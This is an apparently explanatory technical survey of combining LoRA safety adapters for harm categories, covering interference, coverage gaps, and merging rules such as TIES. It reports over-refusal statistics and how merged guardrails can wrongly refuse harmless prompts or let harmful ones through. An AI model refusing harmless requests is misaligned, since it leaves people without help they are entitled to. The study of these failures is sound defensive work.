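# Combining Safety Adapters for Different Harm Categories: Interference and Coverage Gaps

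## Safety adapters, harm categories and the three ways to combine them

A safety adapter is a small set of extra weights that developers train on top of a finished language model to make it detect, refuse or correct harmful content. One adapter usually covers one kind of harm, such as hate speech or fraud. Products face many kinds of harm, so developers end up with several adapters on the same model, often trained by different teams at different times. Adding a fraud adapter may make a hate-speech adapter work worse than it did alone. Some harmful requests may also get past all the adapters, even when each one works as well as it did alone.

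Researchers have combined adapters mostly for ordinary tasks such as mathematics, coding and translation, and less often for safety. A result on coding adapters may not carry over to adapters that refuse hate speech.

### Low-rank adaptation

Most of the adapters discussed here use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a technique from Hu, Shen and colleagues' *LoRA* (2021). A language model is largely a stack of weight matrices, which are big grids of numbers. Each matrix multiplies a vector x, which encodes the text at that point in the computation, and produces another vector h. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every number in the grid. LoRA leaves the original matrix W₀ frozen and trains a correction to add to it:

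W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, which gives BA the same shape as W₀. The rank r is far smaller than d or k. For an input x the layer now computes

h = W₀x + BAx

usually with a constant in front of BA to set its strength. Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so at first the adapter does nothing and the model behaves as it did before.

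A first reduces the input x to r numbers, and B turns those numbers into a change in the output. In *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models*, Zhu, Greenewald and colleagues (2024) found that most of the learning happens in B. They trained adapters for RoBERTa, an older language model, on several language-understanding tasks. Adapters trained on the same task ended up with similar B matrices, while those trained on different tasks did not. The A matrices were similar only when they started from the same random numbers, whatever the task. Adapters with a random, untrained A did nearly as well as those with a trained one. The experiments used general language and image tasks, but if the result also holds for safety adapters, a hate adapter and a fraud adapter differ mainly in B.

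An adapter is much smaller than the matrix it modifies. A square matrix with 12,288 rows, the size found in OpenAI's GPT-3, has about 151 million entries, while a rank-4 adapter for it has 98,304. Hu and colleagues adapted only two types of matrix in GPT-3 at rank 4, which cut the file they had to save from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred adapted versions of the model take up about 354 gigabytes because they share one copy of W₀, whereas a hundred full copies would take 35 terabytes. Swapping adapters also takes little compute, since it only requires subtracting BA and adding another adapter's B′A′. When a policy changes, a team can retrain only the affected adapter.

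Once a developer folds BA into W₀, the adapter applies to every input. Using different adapters for different inputs requires keeping them separate from W₀, which Hu and colleagues describe as workable where speed matters less.

### Three jobs

Some safety adapters only label content. They turn the model into a guard model, which classifies a prompt or a response. *GSPR* (2025) formally defines the output as a safe-or-unsafe indicator together with a category from a fixed list. *IndicGuard* (2026), a guard for Indian languages, is a typical example. It is a rank-16 LoRA adapter on Google's Gemma-3 model. Its prompt lists 23 harm categories and then gives the conversation, and the adapted model reports whether the user's message is safe, whether the response is safe, and which categories they violate. These labels have no effect unless other software acts on them.

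Other adapters make the model refuse. They are trained on harmful questions paired with refusals, as in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025), and they change what the model itself writes.

An adapter can also rewrite a harmful response after the model has generated it. *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs* (Campbell, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) trains one such adapter for each of six harms, including profanity, social bias and violence. Each adapter takes the prompt and the harmful response and produces a corrected version.

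An adapter's job limits how it can be combined with others. Software can collect labels from any number of detectors and compare them. Refusal adapters can in principle share one set of weights, since they all push towards refusing. Rewriters are harder to combine because each one produces a complete text, and two complete texts can't simply be joined into one.

### Harm taxonomies

Harm categories such as "hate" and "fraud" have no natural boundaries, so somebody has to define them. A harm taxonomy is a list of these categories and their definitions, which people use to label training data and divide up adapters. A widely used example comes from MLCommons, an industry association that builds AI benchmarks. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) sets out the taxonomy's twelve categories in three groups.

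| Group | Categories |
|---|---|
| Physical hazards | Violent crimes; sex-related crimes; child sexual exploitation; suicide and self-harm; indiscriminate weapons |
| Non-physical hazards | Intellectual property; defamation; non-violent crimes; hate; privacy |
| Contextual hazards | Specialized advice (election, financial, health, legal); sexual content |

The harm categories are narrower than their names suggest. "Hate" covers responses that demean people for sensitive personal characteristics, but not those that demean them for their profession or politics. Medical advice is acceptable if it carries a disclaimer, and annotators do not check whether it is true. An adapter trained on data with these labels learns the same distinctions.

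The categories also overlap. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) describes an earlier version of the list, whose categories were meant to be mutually exclusive, and warns that the list would need frequent updates. In the 2025 version, each test prompt has one category, but Ghosh and colleagues tell annotators that a response may break the rules of another category, or of several.

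A team doesn't have to train one adapter per category. IndicGuard covers all 23 of its categories with a single adapter, which is simpler to run but harder to update when the list of categories changes. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that guard models with a fixed taxonomy need retraining or relabelled data before they can handle a new category. With separate adapters, a new rule on election advice requires changing only the election-advice adapter. In *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment*, Krishna, Cheng and colleagues (2025) make a similar case for keeping safety out of the main weights, where any update means retraining and redeploying the whole model.

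Campbell and colleagues also note that risk taxonomies depend on culture, regulation and geopolitics. Even within one company, a chatbot for adults and a homework helper for children may need opposite rules on sexual content. For this reason, Ghosh and colleagues let users of their standard switch off the contextual categories. With separate adapters, a developer can switch a category on or off by loading its adapter file or leaving it out.

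Different teams also often own the data for different harms, so it is natural for each to train its own adapter. Few people are allowed to handle data on child sexual exploitation, while a fraud team can gather scam emails by the thousand. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) treats safety as one more domain, like the medical, legal and financial knowledge that developers already keep in separate adapters. Splitting safety itself by category goes a step further than that paper does. Companies have begun to ship modular adapters. IBM offers LoRA adapters to layer on its Granite Guardian guard models for narrower tasks, and IBM Research's *Building AI more like software* describes a library of adapters for safety, factuality and policy checks.

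### One prompt, three systems

Suppose a team has three adapters, for hate, self-harm and fraud, and a user types: "Write an email that will get pensioners to send me their bank PINs."

**Merging** combines the adapters into one fixed set of weights before anyone uses the model. In the simplest version the team adds everything up:

W = W₀ + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₃A₃

The prompt then goes through one model once, with no extra computation. With refusal adapters, the fraud correction B₃A₃ should push the model towards declining. But the hate and self-harm corrections also act on every prompt, even harmless ones. The user gets a refusal if these corrections push the same way or have little effect here, but may get the email if they push against the fraud correction.

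A detail of the arithmetic matters here. The team has to add the products BA. Averaging the A matrices and the B matrices separately and multiplying afterwards gives a different update, as *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) works out for two adapters. With equal weights the result is

¼(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)

Each adapter's own term now has a weight of a quarter instead of a half, and there are two new cross terms. One of them, B₁A₂, applies the second adapter's down-projection and then the first adapter's up-projection, a combination that nobody trained.

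**Routing** chooses or weights the adapters separately for each input:

W(x) = W₀ + g₁(x)B₁A₁ + g₂(x)B₂A₂ + g₃(x)B₃A₃

A component called a router now computes the weights g from the prompt x. For the pensioner email, a good router sets the fraud weight to 1 and the others to 0, so the hate and self-harm adapters have no influence. If a bad router picks self-harm instead, the fraud adapter goes unused, even if it would have handled the email well. Campbell and colleagues' system makes this kind of hard choice, applying one corrector or none. *LoRA on the Go* (2025) uses softer weights on general tasks, giving most of the weight to adapters that look relevant to the input and almost none to unrelated ones.

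**Parallel detection** runs several detectors on the same input and combines their verdicts. This suits labelling adapters, because each one checks for a single thing. IBM's Granite Guardian works in a similar way. According to the documentation page *GraniteGuardian*, the model returns "yes" if a text meets a stated criterion and "no" if it does not. For the pensioner email, the fraud detector should return "yes" and the other two "no". The simplest rule for combining the three answers is to block the prompt if any detector returns "yes". The three sets of weights never mix, so no adapter can affect another's verdict. However, parallel detection takes more computing time, because a LoRA detector changes the model's inner workings and so, as Krishna and colleagues observe, needs its own full run of the model. False alarms also accumulate under this rule, since a single wrong "yes" blocks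 a harmless prompt.

### What can go wrong

**Interference** is a change in an adapter's performance on its own category caused by adding other adapters. If the hate adapter stops 90 of 100 hateful requests alone but 80 when merged with the fraud adapter, interference has reduced the number stopped by ten. Interference could also improve performance. *LoRI* (2025) uses the narrower term "parameter interference" for conflicting updates that make merged adapters perform worse.

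The comparison with the adapter alone is essential, but many published results don't include it. Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026), in *Audit Before You Merge*, added up four LoRA adapters (mathematics, code, general language and medicine) on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Compared with the model with no adapters, accuracy fell from 70.7% to 60.3% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 62.8% to 44.5% on the programming test HumanEval. But when Aharon and colleagues ran adapters singly, three of the six pairings of adapter and test they tried also scored below the bare model, so some of the loss may have nothing to do with the combination.

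That other kind of damage is an **off-target effect**, a change an adapter causes in the model's behavior on inputs outside the category it was trained for. *CLEAR* (2026) gives an example, though its adapter was for harmful requests in general and not for a single category. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an always-on LoRA safety adapter cut the success rate of attacks in the HarmBench test from 32.25% to zero. It also cut accuracy on GSM8K, a set of harmless school mathematics problems, from 75.06% to 66.72%. There was only one adapter, so this drop cannot be interference. It is disputed how general such losses are. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* argues that LoRA training avoids this "safety tax" on reasoning.

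**Over-refusal** means refusing or blocking harmless requests, such as a question about how to kill a stuck computer process. In the same *CLEAR* experiment, refusals of safe prompts rose from 2.8% to 6.4%. On a smaller model, Gemma-2-2B-it, they fell slightly, from 4.8% to 4.4%. Mathematics performance still got worse on that model, so an adapter can evidently weaken mathematics without increasing over-refusal.

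A **coverage gap** is a set of harmful inputs that no adapter in the combined system handles. Suppose someone asks the three-adapter system how to make a nerve agent. The merged model contains no correction for weapons, and the router has no weapons adapter to pick. The three detectors all correctly return "no", so the blocking rule lets the prompt through.

Gaps like this can come from the list of categories itself. *LionGuard 2* (2025), a content moderator, maps the categories of other guards and datasets onto its own, and "misinformation" from the safety dataset BeaverTails has no counterpart. A team that trained one adapter for each LionGuard category would have none for misinformation. MLCommons leaves bias out of its twelve hazards because bias takes a longer conversation to show. A missing category does not guarantee a gap, since an adapter for a related category may catch some of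 the inputs. The base model may also refuse some of them. In the *CLEAR* experiment, Llama-3-8B-Instruct withstood about two thirds of the HarmBench attacks with no adapter.

Unlike the other failures, coverage gaps can exist without interference. If the adapters don't interfere, the combined system handles every harmful input that at least one of the three adapters handles alone, but it still misses the rest. Interference can widen the gap by making the system fail on inputs that an adapter used to handle. Removing interference only restores what the adapters could do separately. A merged model might by luck refuse a harmful input that none of its adapters refused alone, but no one trained it to do so.

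Interference and coverage gaps need different tests. To find interference, a developer reruns each adapter's test set on the combined system and compares the scores. Even if the system scored perfectly on the hate, self-harm and fraud sets, it would still let the nerve-agent request through. Finding that gap requires a test set with weapons prompts, which a team without a weapons adapter has little reason to have.

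## How one adapter disturbs another when their weights are added

Suppose a team adds a hate adapter and a fraud adapter to the same frozen matrix W₀. A hateful prompt reaches this layer as a vector h₁, and the merged layer computes

(W₀ + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂)h₁ = (W₀ + B₁A₁)h₁ + B₂A₂h₁

The first term on the right is what the layer would compute with the hate adapter alone. The second term, B₂A₂h₁, is the disturbance, which is the fraud adapter's off-target effect in this layer when the prompt is hateful. *Unraveling LoRA Interference* (Zhang and Zhou, 2025) uses this identity to explain why adapters often perform worse after a merge.

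Neither B₁ nor A₁ appears in the disturbance, so the hate team can't remove it by improving its own adapter. However, a hate adapter with a stronger effect can tolerate a larger disturbance.

The disturbance is certain to vanish only if A₂h₁ = 0. This is easy to arrange for a single prompt, because in a layer with 4,096 inputs, a rank-8 matrix A₂ maps 4,088 independent directions to zero. But a harm category contains many different prompts. Zhang and Zhou collected RoBERTa-large's internal vectors for examples from ordinary language tasks and found that each extra example typically added a new dimension. With enough varied examples, no nonzero A₂ gives zero for all of them. Zhang and Zhou's training method, OSRM, is therefore designed to make the disturbance small rather than zero.

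The losses can be large. On Meta's Llama3-8B, Zhang and Zhou trained one adapter for each of eight language-understanding tasks, none of them safety tasks, then scaled each adapter by 0.3 and added them together. The average score fell from 87.9 with each task's own adapter to 63.3 with the merged model. The score for judging whether one sentence follows from another fell only from 84.5 to 80.9, while the score for judging whether sentences are grammatical fell from 67.6 to 10.0. Some of this loss comes from the scaling rather than from interference, because multiplying an adapter by 0.3 also weakens it on its own task.

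A merge also carries over any fault in the other adapters. In the four-adapter merge by Aharon and colleagues, the drop in score on school mathematics problems roughly doubled, to 21.7 percentage points, when the set included a defective adapter. A team that saw only that figure might blame the whole drop on a conflict between harm categories, when the defective adapter caused part of it.

### More than two adapters

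With n adapters, the hateful prompt picks up a disturbance from each of the others:

B₂A₂h₁ + B₃A₃h₁ + … + BₙAₙh₁

The triangle inequality limits the size of this sum. The length of a sum of vectors is at most the sum of their lengths, so

‖B₂A₂h₁ + … + BₙAₙh₁‖ ≤ ‖B₂A₂h₁‖ + … + ‖BₙAₙh₁‖

The disturbance is largest when the separate off-target effects all point the same way, because their sizes then add up. For example, with one adapter for each of the twelve MLCommons hazards, the hate adapter might change the layer's output by 1.0 on a hateful prompt while each of the other eleven changes it by 0.1. If those eleven effects point the same way, they add up to 1.1, more than the hate adapter's own contribution. If they are all at right angles to one another, they add up to only √11 × 0.1, or about 0.33, and in other arrangements they may even cancel out.

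Refusal adapters are probably nearer to the worst case than adapters for unrelated tasks, because they all push towards the same behavior. Approving each adapter separately because its off-target effect is under 0.1 gives little protection here. *HiP-LoRA* (2026), which proposes a different way of training adapters, notes that adapters for general tasks can look harmless one at a time but together push a model far from where it started. In its merges of ordinary LoRA adapters, performance often collapsed in particular domains, such as science questions.

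### From one layer to the whole model

The bound covers one layer, and a language model has dozens. The next layer receives h₁′ + δ instead of h₁′, where δ is whatever remains of the first disturbance. Using primes for the next layer's weights, its output is

(W₀′ + B₁′A₁′)(h₁′ + δ) + B₂′A₂′(h₁′ + δ)

Now the base weights and the hate adapter also receive an altered input, and the fraud adapter adds a new disturbance. If every layer increased the error by 10%, an error from the first of 32 layers would be about 19 times as large by the last. This is only an illustration, since real layers can also shrink errors, but a small bound on the disturbance added in each layer doesn't imply a small change in the final output.

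Whether the model still refuses depends on how likely it was to refuse before the merge, as well as on the size of the final change. A small disturbance can change the outcome in a borderline case, while a model that was almost certain to refuse may still do so after a large one. Because a language model writes one token at a time, a different first word can also lead to a different answer. *Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces* (2026) describes a failure of this kind, in which merging adapters brought back reasoning text in the output. The paper locates the conflict in the model's final layers and concludes that the effects of adapters do not simply add up, even though their weights do.

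### A worked example

A small example shows how the same two adapters can cause both missed and false refusals. Suppose each adapter has rank one, so that A is a single row, a, and B is a single column. Both adapters write to the same output direction, which represents refusal, so each adds its own dot product a · h to the refusal score. The base model adds nothing to the score, and the model refuses when the score is above 0.9.

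Adapter 1 has a₁ = (1, 0) and adapter 2 has a₂ = (0.6, 0.8). The harmful prompt, from category 1, has h = (1, 0), and the harmless prompt has h = (0.6, 0.2).

| Weights in use | Harmful prompt (1, 0) | Harmless prompt (0.6, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter 1 alone | 1.0, refuses | 0.6, answers |
| Adapter 2 alone | 0.6, answers | 0.52, answers |
| Sum of both | 1.6, refuses | 1.12, refuses wrongly |
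| Average of both | 0.8, answers wrongly | 0.56, answers |
| Adapter 1 plus an opposed adapter 2 | 0.4, answers wrongly | 0.08, answers |

On its own, adapter 1 handles both prompts correctly. Adding adapter 2 at full strength produces a false refusal, because two scores that are each below the threshold add up to one above it. Averaging avoids the false refusal but halves adapter 1's contribution, and adapter 2 makes up only part of the loss. In the last row, adapter 2 has the opposite sign, as it might if its training data taught the model to answer a type of question it used to refuse. The disturbance is then −0.6, which cancels most of adapter 1's effect.

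In this example the team can fix the sum by multiplying it by 0.7, which gives 1.12 for the harmful prompt and 0.78 for the harmless one. With more adapters there may be no such factor. Suppose four adapters respond to four perpendicular directions, and a harmless prompt is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Each adapter alone gives it a score of 0.5, but their sum gives it 2.0. The sum gives a harmful prompt at (1, 0, 0, 0) a score of 1.0. Any factor that keeps the harmful prompt's score above 0.9 also keeps the harmless prompt's score above 0.9.

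Some harmless prompts partly resemble harmful ones. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) compared three models' internal representations of prompts and found that wrongly refused harmless prompts lie closer to malicious prompts than normal prompts do. These were single models, without any merging.

### Why orthogonal weights are not enough

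A natural idea is to keep the two updates orthogonal, meaning at right angles when each matrix is treated as one long list of numbers. To check this, multiply the two matrices entry by entry and add up the results. For rank-one adapters with output directions b₁ and b₂, the total is

(b₁ · b₂)(a₁ · a₂)

This is zero whenever b₁ and b₂ are perpendicular, regardless of a₁ and a₂. But a₂ · h₁ can still be large, so adapter 2 can act on prompts from category 1.

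In the example above, let adapter 1 write to (1, 0) and adapter 2 to (0, 1), so that their updates are now exactly orthogonal. On the harmful prompt, the merged layer adds (1.0, 0.6), where adapter 1 alone would add (1.0, 0). The disturbance is as long as before but points in a different direction. If later layers use only the first number to decide on refusal, the disturbance has no effect on that decision. If they subtract half of the second number from the first, the score is 0.7 and the model answers the harmful prompt.

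*LoRI* argues that interference between approximately orthogonal adapters is negligible on average. Zhang and Zhou object that such methods are based only on the weights and don't account for the inputs. The identity supports their objection, because the disturbance depends on h₁. *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) also found that strictly orthogonal adapter outputs did not keep concepts separate in image generators.

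There is also good evidence that nearly orthogonal adapters can do much the same thing. Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Mostly Reading*, trained 150 adapters on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each on a different Wikipedia article and questions about it. The cosine between two adapters' updates, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are orthogonal, averaged 0.0066 and never exceeded 0.013. But when the model had the article in its context, a random adapter trained on another article gave 82% of the improvement that the article's own adapter gave. Most of what the adapters had learned was a shared skill of extracting answers from a text.

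The random starting values of A partly explain why two adapters can behave alike but have very different weights. Pulici and colleagues calculate that two adapters given identical training signals, but started from different random A matrices, would have a cosine of only about 0.0018. A low cosine is therefore poor evidence that two adapters do different things. A hate adapter and a fraud adapter could have a low cosine and still both push the model towards refusing the same prompts, though the experiment did not involve safety adapters.

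### Training together and training apart

The alternative to merging is joint training, in which one set of weights learns from all the categories at once. Each category has a loss, a number that is high when the model does badly on that category's examples. The gradient of the loss is the direction in weight space in which it rises fastest, and training moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction. *Recon* (2023), a paper on training one model for many tasks, gives the effect of one task's step on another. If g₁ and g₂ are the gradients for categories 1 and 2, a small step of size η for category 2 changes category 1's loss by approximately

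−η (g₁ · g₂)

If the dot product is positive, the step helps both categories. If it is negative, the step for category 2 makes category 1 worse, which is called a **gradient conflict**. Gradient conflict can lead to **negative transfer**, where a category performs worse after joint training than it would have after training alone.

Joint training allows developers to correct a conflict as it happens. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020) proposes a simple rule, which removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other. Say g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−0.6, 0.8). Their dot product is −0.6, so a step for category 1 raises category 2's loss. The rule replaces g₁ with

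g₁ − (g₁ · g₂ / ‖g₂‖²) g₂ = (0.64, 0.48)

which is perpendicular to g₂. A small step along the corrected direction still lowers category 1's loss, at 64% of the original rate, and to a first approximation leaves category 2's loss alone.

Teams that train their adapters separately never compute this dot product. The conflict appears only at the merge, when both adapters are already finished. A similar calculation then applies to the disturbance. Let u be the direction in which a change to the layer's output raises category 1's loss fastest, scaled by how fast it rises. Adding a small second adapter changes the loss by about

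u · (B₂A₂h₁)

A disturbance that points along u does damage, one against u helps, and one at right angles to u has little immediate effect. The length of the disturbance therefore sets only an upper limit on the damage in this approximation.

It is hard to say how often separately trained adapters oppose each other. In experiments on general tasks, *LoRA on the Go* found a negative cosine similarity between the weights in about 16% of the pairs of adapters that its router selected together. This figure measures how often the weights were opposed, not how often combining them did damage, and it comes from a selection that favored adapters relevant to the same input.

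Pulici and colleagues directly compared joint training with merging by testing whether a model could fill in facts from an article without seeing it. They measured how much of the individual adapters' advantage over the base model survived. For groups of 16 or more articles, joint training kept 94% and merging only 12% to 16%. With the article in the prompt, merging kept 87% to 89%, so it preserved most of the shared skill but little of the specific knowledge. The estimates for specific knowledge are rough, with a range of 70% to 139% for joint training, but the ranges for merging all end at 32% or below. Safety adapters might follow the same pattern, with a merged model keeping a general tendency to refuse while losing the details of what counts as defamation or election advice. These experiments don't show this. Joint training also gives up the independence that makes separate adapters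 attractive.

Gradient conflict is also a weaker warning sign of poor performance than the term suggests. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) counted conflicting gradient pairs throughout training and found that the count did not correlate well with performance. *PiKE* (2025), which studies how to mix training data, reports that conflicts are common in vision models and small language models but rare in large language models, where the gradients of different tasks are usually aligned or close to orthogonal.

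The gradients of safety training can oppose those of other fine-tuning. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) measured the cosine between the gradient of a customer's fine-tuning task and that of safety training. It was 0.02 when the customer's data contained nothing harmful, −0.05 when a quarter of the data was harmful, and −0.16 when all of it was. *NeuronGuard* (2026) also found opposed gradients in a large fraction of fine-tuning steps. When the two gradients conflict, it corrects one of them, chosen at random so that neither objective is always favored.

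Both papers examine conflicts between safety and another goal, not between two harm categories. Adapters trained to refuse different kinds of harm should mostly change the model's behavior in the same direction. Conflict seems more likely over borderline questions, for example if a medical-advice adapter learns to answer a question about the maximum dose of a painkiller and a self-harm adapter learns to refuse it.

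### When merging provably works

Xu, Min and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Margin Perspective on LoRA* that under certain conditions merged adapters keep working on all their tasks. They analyze a linear classifier, which multiplies an input vector by a single matrix to get one score per class, then picks the class with the highest score. The margin of an example is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, so a positive margin means a correct answer. A dataset's margin is the smallest margin among its examples. Xu and colleagues divide this by the overall magnitude of the weight matrix, because doubling every weight doubles the margins without changing any decision.

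The main condition is that the inputs are nearly orthogonal. All input vectors have length 1. The dot product of any two examples from the same task is at most ε₁ in absolute value, and that of any two from different tasks is at most ε₂. The ε₂ limit also applies when one example comes from a new task and the other from the original training data. In the strict version, both limits are zero.

Under the penalty on large weights that Xu and colleagues assume, the disturbance B₂A₂h₁ is zero if every hateful prompt is perpendicular to every fraud prompt. The penalty makes the best possible adapter a weighted combination of its training vectors, so it outputs zero for any input perpendicular to all of them.

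The merged classifier is W₀ + α₁B₁A₁ + … + αₙBₙAₙ, where each α is the weight given to one adapter. In the strict case, Xu and colleagues prove that its margin on task i is

γᵢαᵢΘᵢ / √(ρ² + α₁²Θ₁² + … + αₙ²Θₙ²)

where γᵢ is adapter i's margin alone, Θᵢ is the size of that adapter, and ρ is the size of W₀. The result is positive for every adapter with a positive weight, so the merged classifier gets all the training examples right. But the margin shrinks as the number of adapters grows. If the base model and all the adapters have the same margin γ, the best choice of weights gives γ/√(n + 1). That is half of γ for three adapters and about 28% of it for twelve. The best weights favor adapters with small margins before the division by size, as these need the most help. Xu and colleagues turn this into a merging rule, MaLoRA.

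When inputs are only nearly orthogonal, the true margins differ from the values these formulas give by an error that shrinks as ε₁ and ε₂ shrink. The guarantee of correct answers holds only while this error is smaller than the margin, and adding adapters reduces the margin.

The condition on examples from the same task is hard to meet. The proof requires (N − 1)ε₁ < 1, where N is the number of training examples for a task and ε₁ is the largest similarity between any two of them. Xu and colleagues measured similarities in CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity. Comments of the same class and the same type of toxicity had an average similarity of 0.053. The largest similarity must be at least that high, so the proof could cover no more than 19 training comments, while real adapters train on thousands.

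The theory's predictions are more accurate than its assumptions. In tests with four image models, the predicted adapter weights closely matched the best weights found by exhaustive search. Xu and colleagues also merged four CivilComments adapters, for threats, obscenity, identity attacks and sexually explicit comments, on a small language model that had already learned to detect insults. Six merging methods, including a plain average, kept between 97.6% and 98.3% of the accuracy that each adapter had on its own type of comment. This experiment tested harm categories directly and found little interference. However, the adapters all answered the same kind of yes-or-no question about comments, which makes them much easier to combine than adapters for chatbot refusals.

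Low average similarity doesn't seem to explain that success. Across types of toxicity, the average similarities were 0.018 for comments of the same class and 0.011 for different classes. The averages were also small for wildlife photographs from different locations, at 0.060 and −0.033, yet merging kept only about 65% of the adapters' accuracy. The average can be low even when many pairs are strongly related, and the theorem requires a limit on the similarity of every pair.

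Harm categories in general probably don't meet the orthogonality condition, because harmful prompts have too much in common. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) fitted simple detectors for 55 kinds of harm to the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In all but one layer, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the variation among the detectors. They trained each detector on only ten harmful prompts, so the overlap may be exaggerated. In Gemma-2-9B-IT, *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) found more separation between the directions for refusing harmful requests and for refusing questions about the model itself, but they still weren't orthogonal (cosine 0.25).

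Suppose a component common to all harmful prompts makes up a quarter of each vector's squared length, and the rest is unrelated between categories. Then any two prompts from different categories have a dot product of 0.25. A rank-one adapter that responds with strength 1.0 to a typical fraud prompt would respond with strength 0.25 to a hateful one. With twelve such adapters, all pushing towards refusal, the other eleven would together add 2.75 to the hate adapter's own response of 1.0. This would make the model even more certain to refuse the hateful prompt, but it might also make the model more likely to refuse harmless prompts that share some of the common component.

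## Merging rules that try to remove the conflict

Simply adding the adapters' updates together leaves all the interference between them in the merged model. Some proposed rules edit the updates before adding them, while others change how developers train the adapters. The experiments comparing these rules use ordinary language and image tasks, not harm categories, so they only suggest how well the rules would work for safety.

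### Weighted addition

The simplest rule, called task arithmetic, adds up the updates and multiplies the sum by one number:

W = W₀ + λ(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + … + BₙAₙ)

Developers usually try several values of λ and keep the one that scores best on held-out examples. *Model merging with SVD to tie the Knots* (2024) tests values from 0.1 to 1.0. A smaller λ weakens the disturbance and the adapter's own contribution by the same proportion.

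Addition works as well as it does because the adapters share a base model. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, explain that models fine-tuned from the same starting point tend to stay in one region of weight space where the loss is low. They also give a bound. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the full weights of two models, the loss of their average is at most

½(loss of θ₁ + loss of θ₂) + (L/8)‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

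where L limits how sharply the loss can curve. This promises less for harm categories than it seems to. Take the loss on hateful prompts. The hate model's loss is low, but the fraud model's loss may be high because it never learned about hate. A merged model could be about halfway between the two and still satisfy the bound.

A team can also give each adapter its own weight in each layer. In *LoRA Soups*, Prabhakar, Li and colleagues (2024) learn these weights from a small sample of both adapters' training data. They combined a mathematics adapter and a coding adapter on Llama-7B and tested the result on word problems with large numbers, which the model solved by writing code. Their method beat other merging methods by 43% on average and joint training by 12%. The test measured whether two skills work together on one problem, not whether each adapter keeps its performance on its own category.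 The comparison also favored their method, because their versions of the other merging methods merged the A and B matrices separately.

### Adding products or adding factors

An adapter file stores A and B, not their product, so it is tempting to average each of them separately, which brings in the cross terms B₁A₂ and B₂A₁ described earlier. The difference from averaging the products has a neat form:

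½(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂) − ½(B₁ + B₂) · ½(A₁ + A₂) = ¼(B₁ − B₂)(A₁ − A₂)

The right-hand side is zero if the two adapters have the same A or the same B. Teams that all freeze the same random A can therefore average their Bs without error. If both A and B differ, there is usually an error.

Suppose adapter 1 reads the first input and writes to the first output, while adapter 2 reads the second input and writes to the second output. Averaging the products turns the input (1, 0) into (0.5, 0), which is half of adapter 1's effect. Averaging the factors turns it into (0.25, 0.25), so half of the result is in adapter 2's output.

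Averaging B and A separately can even erase an adapter. Flipping the sign of every number in both B and A leaves BA unchanged, so two files can hold the same adapter with opposite signs, and their factors then average to zero. Averaging the products BA instead preserves the adapter.

The number of cross terms grows quickly with the number of adapters. Twelve adapters produce 132 cross terms and only 12 trained products. *Amortizing Federated Adaptation* (2026) calls the cross terms "chimeric". It concerns federated learning, in which many participants train copies of an adapter and a server combines them. The server does this repeatedly, and the error compounds with each round, according to *CFLoRA* (2026).

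The choice is easy to miss in practice. In the widely used adapter library described in Hugging Face's *PEFT welcomes new merging methods*, the "linear" option combines the As and Bs separately. The "cat" option places the matrices side by side, and the result behaves as if both adapters were active. A team that picks "linear" expecting the sum of the products will also get the cross terms. AdapterHub's *Merging Adapters* describes another library that offers both kinds of merging.

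Placing matrices side by side adds up their ranks, so twelve rank-16 adapters become one of rank 192. A team can fold an update of any rank into W₀, but a team that wants a small adapter file has to compress the sum, usually by singular value decomposition (SVD). SVD splits a matrix into rank-one pieces ordered by strength, and the team keeps only the strongest. *LoRA Merging with SVD* describes a trade-off in which merging the products performs better than merging the factors but loses the small file format. Compression might also weaken protection in some categories more than others, because if one category's adapter makes only small changes, its pieces may be among the weakest and be dropped first.

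### TIES: a vote on every entry

Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, trace much of the damage to individual entries in the weights. One adapter may raise an entry while another lowers it, and addition then cancels much of both changes. TIES handles each entry separately, in three steps:

1. Trim each adapter's update by keeping its largest entries, typically the top 20% by size, and setting the rest to zero.
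2. Elect a sign for each entry. Add up the sizes of the positive changes and the sizes of the negative ones, and choose the sign with the larger total.
3. Average the changes that have the winning sign, ignoring zeros and all changes with the other sign.

The developer then multiplies the result by λ and adds it to the base weights.

Suppose three adapters change the same entry by +0.9, −0.5 and −0.3, and all three changes survive trimming. The positive total is 0.9 and the negative total is 0.8, so the rule keeps the positive change and drops the two negative ones. The merged change is +0.9, where plain addition would give +0.1. This moves the entry in the opposite direction to the one the other two adapters learned.

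A slightly different value can reverse a vote this close. If the second change were −0.7, negative would win by 1.0 to 0.9 and the merged entry would be −0.5. Hugging Face's library can also count signs without regard to size. Negative then wins the original example by two to one, and the entry becomes −0.4. Hugging Face reports that counting often works better, although voting by size was the default.

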